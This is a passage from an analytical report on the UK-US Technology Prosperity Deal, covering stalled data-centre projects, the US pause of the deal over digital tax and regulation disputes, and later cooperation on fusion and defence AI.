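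OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identified the regulatory problem as copyright, since Britain had not settled when developers may train AI on protected works. OpenAI gave no date for a restart. Later press reports described the move as a withdrawal, though in April the company had said it was still exploring the project.

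OpenAI's reasons for the pause are credible but probably incomplete. British industry already paid high electricity prices when OpenAI joined the project seven months earlier. Since then, OpenAI had begun cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* reports that industry observers also pointed to construction delays at Nscale.

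Ben Spencer, the Conservatives' shadow science minister, accused Labour of chasing headlines from large technology companies while neglecting British start-ups and "the fundamentals" that attract investment. The science department replied that it was still working with OpenAI to expand British computing capacity (The National, *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, 2026).

The Loughton project was in trouble by then too. The trade publication Capacity cited the Guardian's finding that the site was still being used as a scaffolding yard. In October, Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out. It did not explain why, but grid officials had reportedly told Nscale to expect no power there until the 2030s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking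 for other sources of power.

Microsoft said the decision concerned "a single site" and that its partnership with Nscale would continue. It did not announce a cut to its £22 billion pledge. The loss was still significant because ministers had presented the Loughton supercomputer as a centrepiece of the investment.

The government had tied two of its best-known projects to Nscale, a company that was struggling to build on time elsewhere as well as having difficulty with the British grid. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, reports that Nscale's flagship site in Norway was six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running.

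Other plans moved forward. Google's Hertfordshire data centre was ready to open when the company made its pledge. In January 2026, planning in Lanarkshire progressed when ministers designated it an AI Growth Zone, an area where the government encourages data centres. DataVita will develop the zone with CoreWeave, and ministers forecast £8.2 billion of private investment and more than 3,400 jobs, according to a statement published by UK Parliament (2026).

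It is hard to know how much of the £31 billion companies have spent. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the science department audits the private investments it announces. Narayan did not mention an audit in his reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and described a larger total of £100 billion as money that firms "have pledged".

### Who gains

Supporters argue that Britain needs American capital to get modern computing power quickly. According to Stanford University figures cited by ITPro, private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in a single year and $4.5 billion into AI in Britain. Adnan Masood, an AI researcher at the technology company UST, told the magazine that the deal could compress a decade of construction into a couple of years "if power and permitting cooperate". The development at Loughton ran into problems with power.

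The deal's potential benefits to research depend less on new buildings. The trade association techUK argued in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that it could give British scientists and start-ups larger datasets and more computing power than they would otherwise have. Common standards might also help British companies sell to American customers. But techUK acknowledged that nobody had yet decided which projects would go ahead, who would lead them or how much money they would get.

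Lentini and Adam found similar gaps. They welcomed the plan for a ministerial working group and annual reviews, but wanted public targets and deadlines for each commitment. They expected the group to meet by March 2026, six months after the signing. But under the memorandum, the six months start when it takes effect, and that depends on progress with the May 2025 tariff deal. When an MP asked in May 2026 how far ministers had got in setting up the group, the science department replied only that ministerial-level discussions were continuing.

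Critics worry most about dependence. Masood warned that buyers could become tied to American chips, cloud services and software, and summed up the deal as "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." RUSI saw a risk to Britain's power to regulate the companies it was courting. Hogan Lovells asked who would control the infrastructure and models, and whether anyone would hold a "kill switch". A cutoff looked less hypothetical after June 2026, when Washington temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Putting the chips in Essex or Northumberland would not protect British users from such a ban.

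The government replies that it can welcome American companies while regulating them and supporting British alternatives. In *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*, Narayan (2026) stressed that foreign companies must obey British law, and pointed to competition measures against Google and Apple and an investigation into Microsoft's business software. He also cited a new Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in young British companies and can help them find early customers in government. These measures show that Britain has kept some regulatory power, but start-ups backed by the fund cannot soon replace Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud.

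A related complaint is that most of the profits and expertise will end up in America. John Bates, chief executive of the software company SER Group, told ITPro that Britain could become "little more than an outsourcing hub". Hogan Lovells cites the British competition regulator's observation that any extra innovation after a cross-border takeover "tends to happen predominantly in the country of the acquirer". Ministers can cite IonQ as a counterexample. The American quantum company bought Oxford Ionics and is setting up a research and manufacturing centre in Oxford. Whether that is typical will depend on where companies put their research teams, since a finished data centre needs relatively few staff.

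Energy is the most immediate constraint. Lentini and Adam, who support the deal, consider affordable energy critical to its success. Bates objected to the strain data centres put on water supplies and local infrastructure, and Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that the British public largely opposes the construction the deal relies on.

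The governments' answer lies partly in the memorandum's plans to speed up nuclear power, which may help in the long run. But even if regulators meet their targets, a new reactor design could spend two years in review, and its developer would then have to build the plant. By comparison, Nscale had intended to install its chips at Loughton in early 2027.

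## The trade dispute that paused the deal, and what went ahead in 2026

The United States paused the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, less than three months after Trump and Starmer signed it. It did so because American officials were unhappy with British taxes, online safety law and food standards, not because of AI. The deal's terms let them withhold technology cooperation until they saw progress on trade. Nuclear cooperation restarted in January 2026, and by late October the two governments had announced new joint work in fusion and defence, but the deal had not fully resumed.

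### A start date that depends on trade

Under Section III of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the technology deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff and trade framework of May 2025. The same section allows either government to end the technology deal by written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, it lapses 180 days after the notice arrives.

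The timetable in Section IV runs from the start date. Within six months, a group of ministers would meet to set priorities and oversee the joint projects. Within twelve months, and every year after that, the governments would hold formal talks to review progress and decide what to do next.

The governments did not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge it. Either side can therefore decide that the trade talks are going too slowly and hold back its part of the technology work without giving notice or breaking a commitment. The condition suited Washington better than London. The Americans had a long list of trade demands, and a delay would embarrass Starmer more than Trump because Starmer had called the deal a "generational step change".

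The Economic Prosperity Deal is itself only a set of general terms without legal force. It left a 10% American tariff on most British goods but lowered the rates for some products, while Britain opened its market to more American beef and ethanol. Lentini and Adam (2026), in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, reviewed the results after a year. Their review and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, give the following picture:

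| Subject | When the US paused the technology deal | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10% tariff on the first 100,000 British cars a year, since June 2025 | No change |
| Beef | British quota open to American producers; American quota not yet open | Both quotas open since 1 January |
| Medicines | Agreement in principle | Final text since 2 April |
| Steel and aluminium | 25% tariff; no date for the promised quota | Still no quota; 25% rate only for products with at least 95% British metal |
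| Product standards and digital trade | Little sign of progress | Little movement |

Britain could reasonably have called this substantive progress in December. It had carried out its promises on beef and ethanol, and the United States had yet to open its own beef quota. But the American complaints were mostly about issues the governments had only agreed to keep discussing, or on which Britain had refused to make concessions.

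### The pause of December 2025

The pause probably began in the week of 8 December. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reports that British officials told the Financial Times it had started "last week"; the Financial Times story appeared on 15 December. According to TechInformed, the New York Times had first reported the pause in an article dated 13 December, citing two people familiar with the decision. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that British officials publicly confirmed the pause on 16 December. The White House did not immediately comment.

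Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, and Liz Kendall, the science secretary, had been in Washington the week before the confirmation for talks on steel, whisky tariffs and critical minerals. Kyle's office said the two sides had agreed to continue negotiating in January. A British official, speaking to City AM, described the American approach as "hardball negotiating" and said, "We'll stand our ground."

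### What Washington wanted changed

The Digital Services Tax was the oldest complaint. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. As Kirkwood explains, the tax applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users. A large search company that earned £1 billion from British users would owe about £20 million a year. The tax brings in about £800 million a year.

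Most companies above the thresholds are American. In its May 2025 *Fact Sheet* on the new trade terms, the Office of the US Trade Representative called the tax "discriminatory" and "unjustified" and wanted Britain to remove it promptly. American technology companies also pressed for its removal. According to the campaign group TaxWatch, trade associations representing the largest of them backed retaliatory taxes and tariffs against Britain.

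Britain replies that the tax depends on a company's size and business, not its nationality. The Treasury called it "fair" and "proportionate" in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). Ministers also describe it as a stopgap until countries reform the international tax system. Under a 2021 global agreement, governments would have dropped such taxes in return for a new way of sharing the right to tax multinationals. But Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, which made Britain's condition for repeal much harder to meet.

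The second complaint concerned the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Trump administration has attacked similar European rules as censorship. Kirkwood thinks online safety may be even more contentious than the tax. It is also harder to compromise on, since negotiators can reduce a tax rate by degrees more easily than a duty to protect children. British ministers said they would not negotiate away either the tax or their digital regulation.

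On food, American officials object to British restrictions on genetically modified products and to farm chemical rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU. British ministers replied that the May terms had let in more American beef without lowering British standards. Britain has also committed to an agreement with the EU that would ease border checks on food and plants. Following European food rules more closely to get that agreement leaves Britain less room to accept American ones. In September 2026 Trump's trade envoy accused Britain of choosing the EU over the US, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026).

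The dispute over industrial standards is more technical. Exporters want laboratories in their own country to certify that products meet the other country's rules, which saves them a second round of testing. Lentini and Adam report that different approaches to regulation and different readings of world trade rules have slowed talks on this. They think small, low-risk steps in this area could still help businesses.

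Accounts of the pause differ on how much the tax mattered. Reuters, following the New York Times, lists it with online safety and food. City AM connects the pause to the Budget of November 2025, in which Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, kept the tax. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports that include the Financial Times story, emphasises non-tariff barriers, particularly food rules, and treats the tax as a separate dispute. The Budget alone is a weak explanation, because the tax already existed when Trump signed the deal. Keeping it may still have disappointed American officials, since City AM reports that British officials had looked in spring 2025 for ways to soften its effect on American companies.

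### Talks and threats in 2026

The clearest official account of the restart is a letter of 8 May 2026 from Chris Bryant, the trade minister, summarised in the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). He wrote that the United States had paused the deal and that "we reopened collaboration on the civil nuclear pillar" in January. The Financial Times did not report the restart until 25 February. The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government was still discussing "resuming work" on the deal. In April Narayan said those discussions included "future governance and delivery timelines". Lentini and Adam found in May that most of the work had been on hold for several months.

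Meanwhile, the trade framework became less predictable. In February the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs, which removed the legal basis for the 10% charge on British goods. Trump replaced it with a temporary 10% tariff under another law. When that ran out in July, he announced a third 10% tariff under a different legal power, with some exemptions, on the ground that Britain only partly bans imports made with forced labour. Lentini and Adam observe that every new American tariff or investigation makes businesses ask whether the May commitments will hold.

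On 23 April Trump said in the Oval Office that the United States would probably impose a "big tariff" on Britain unless it dropped its digital tax, according to City AM's *Trump threatens UK tariffs over digital tax row*. Sutherland (2026) quotes his complaint that countries with such taxes "think they're going to make an easy buck". On 26 June Trump promised a 100% tariff on any European country that implements a digital services tax, which would override existing trade deals. He did not name Britain, and he was responding to taxes that other countries were about to introduce, so it was unclear whether the threat covered Britain's tax, which dates from 2020.

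Kyle was more positive about the technology deal. At a conference in Brussels on 5 June, he credited it with £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity and suggested a similar deal with the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That is almost ten times the £31 billion that companies pledged before the signing. Most of the governments' joint work was on hold when he spoke, so that work can account for little of the total.

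Starmer announced on 22 June that he would resign, and Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. Burnham had suggested beforehand that he would enforce technology regulation more firmly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism", Kirkwood writes. But days before he took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

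The pressure continued despite the reassurance. In mid-August Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the tariff threats were "not a bluff", according to The Spectator Australia's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026). On 19 August *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) described the government's stated willingness to discuss the tax as a concession. But Politico reported, according to Kirkwood, that ministers still meant to replace the tax only once a global solution was in place. That was close to the Treasury's existing position, so the concession may have been mostly a change of tone.

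On 21 September, British civil society organisations asked Burnham and his chancellor, John Healey, to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. In their letter, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), they argued that technology multinationals often pay a lower tax rate than businesses with physical shops. Their proposal would widen the dispute considerably, because companies that only sell access to AI models probably fall outside the current tax, and the leading ones are American.

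Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, accepted in *Build, don’t beg* that Britain should keep negotiating. But he argued that it "cannot negotiate away geopolitical uncertainty" and should make itself a better place to invest and build. The advice fits the technology deal well, since slow grid connections have delayed data centres and trade concessions would not shorten those delays.

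In late October Kirkwood still described the deal's revival as partial and the talks on the tax and online safety as stalled.

### Has the deal ever taken effect?

Neither government appears to have announced when the deal became operative. When an MP asked about its legal status in January 2026, Narayan replied that it was a non-binding "political and policy-level understanding" and did not say whether it was operative.

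Bryant's letter leaves unclear whether the deal had taken effect before the pause. He wrote that the ministerial group would meet when cooperation "is resumed in full", which implies that cooperation had begun. In November 2025 Narayan had also said officials were already working with their American counterparts to carry out the deal. But officials can start joint work before an agreement formally takes effect, and Washington found the required progress on trade lacking.

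Whether the governments have missed their own deadlines depends on whether the deal took effect when it was signed. If it did, ministers should have met by March 2026 and held the first annual review by September. If it never took effect, neither deadline applies yet. The second reading fits American conduct better, but no public statement confirms either one.

### Fusion and defence

Some cooperation continued during the dispute. The two governments signed a memorandum on critical minerals in February 2026, and British ministers hosted senior American officials in London that spring for a meeting on quantum technology.

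Fusion produced more specific plans. Fusion reactors would generate energy by joining hydrogen nuclei, as the sun does, and researchers need powerful computers to model the extremely hot gas inside them. On 14 September the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced that the countries would sign two agreements that day at a summit in London:

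- a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which would combine their work on AI, computing and fusion;
- a joint statement on closer cooperation in regulating fusion energy.

Both agreements match the fusion plans in the Technology Prosperity Deal. The department did not announce a joint budget for either. It mentioned £125 million of British money for an AI Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, including £45 million for a supercomputer. Its forecast of more than 10,000 jobs by 2030 covers the whole British fusion industry, so it does not measure how many jobs the two agreements will add.

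The defence plan is at an earlier stage. On 22 September, the day Burnham first met Trump as prime minister, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced the "launch of work" on an AI and Autonomy partnership. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce would work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. They would develop AI and autonomous systems that both countries' forces can use together to detect threats and protect infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace.

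The governments have named the two bodies and a purpose, but no projects, budget or dates. According to Stan (2026), in *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that evening that "we are developing" the partnership, but gave no further detail.

When Downing Street announced the partnership, it also said the two countries had fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone built in Plymouth. The test took place in British waters the week before, and was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. It was part of AUKUS, the existing defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, and did not result from the new partnership.

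Burnham also called in his UN speech for a single set of global principles and standards for AI. He plans to pursue them through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, with a leaders' summit in Manchester that November. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI.

The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham will need American agreement for any joint text. He may have more success with technical standards for measuring AI models than with rules on what companies may build, because the British and American institutes already planned to work on such standards under the Technology Prosperity Deal and Trump objected to control of AI.
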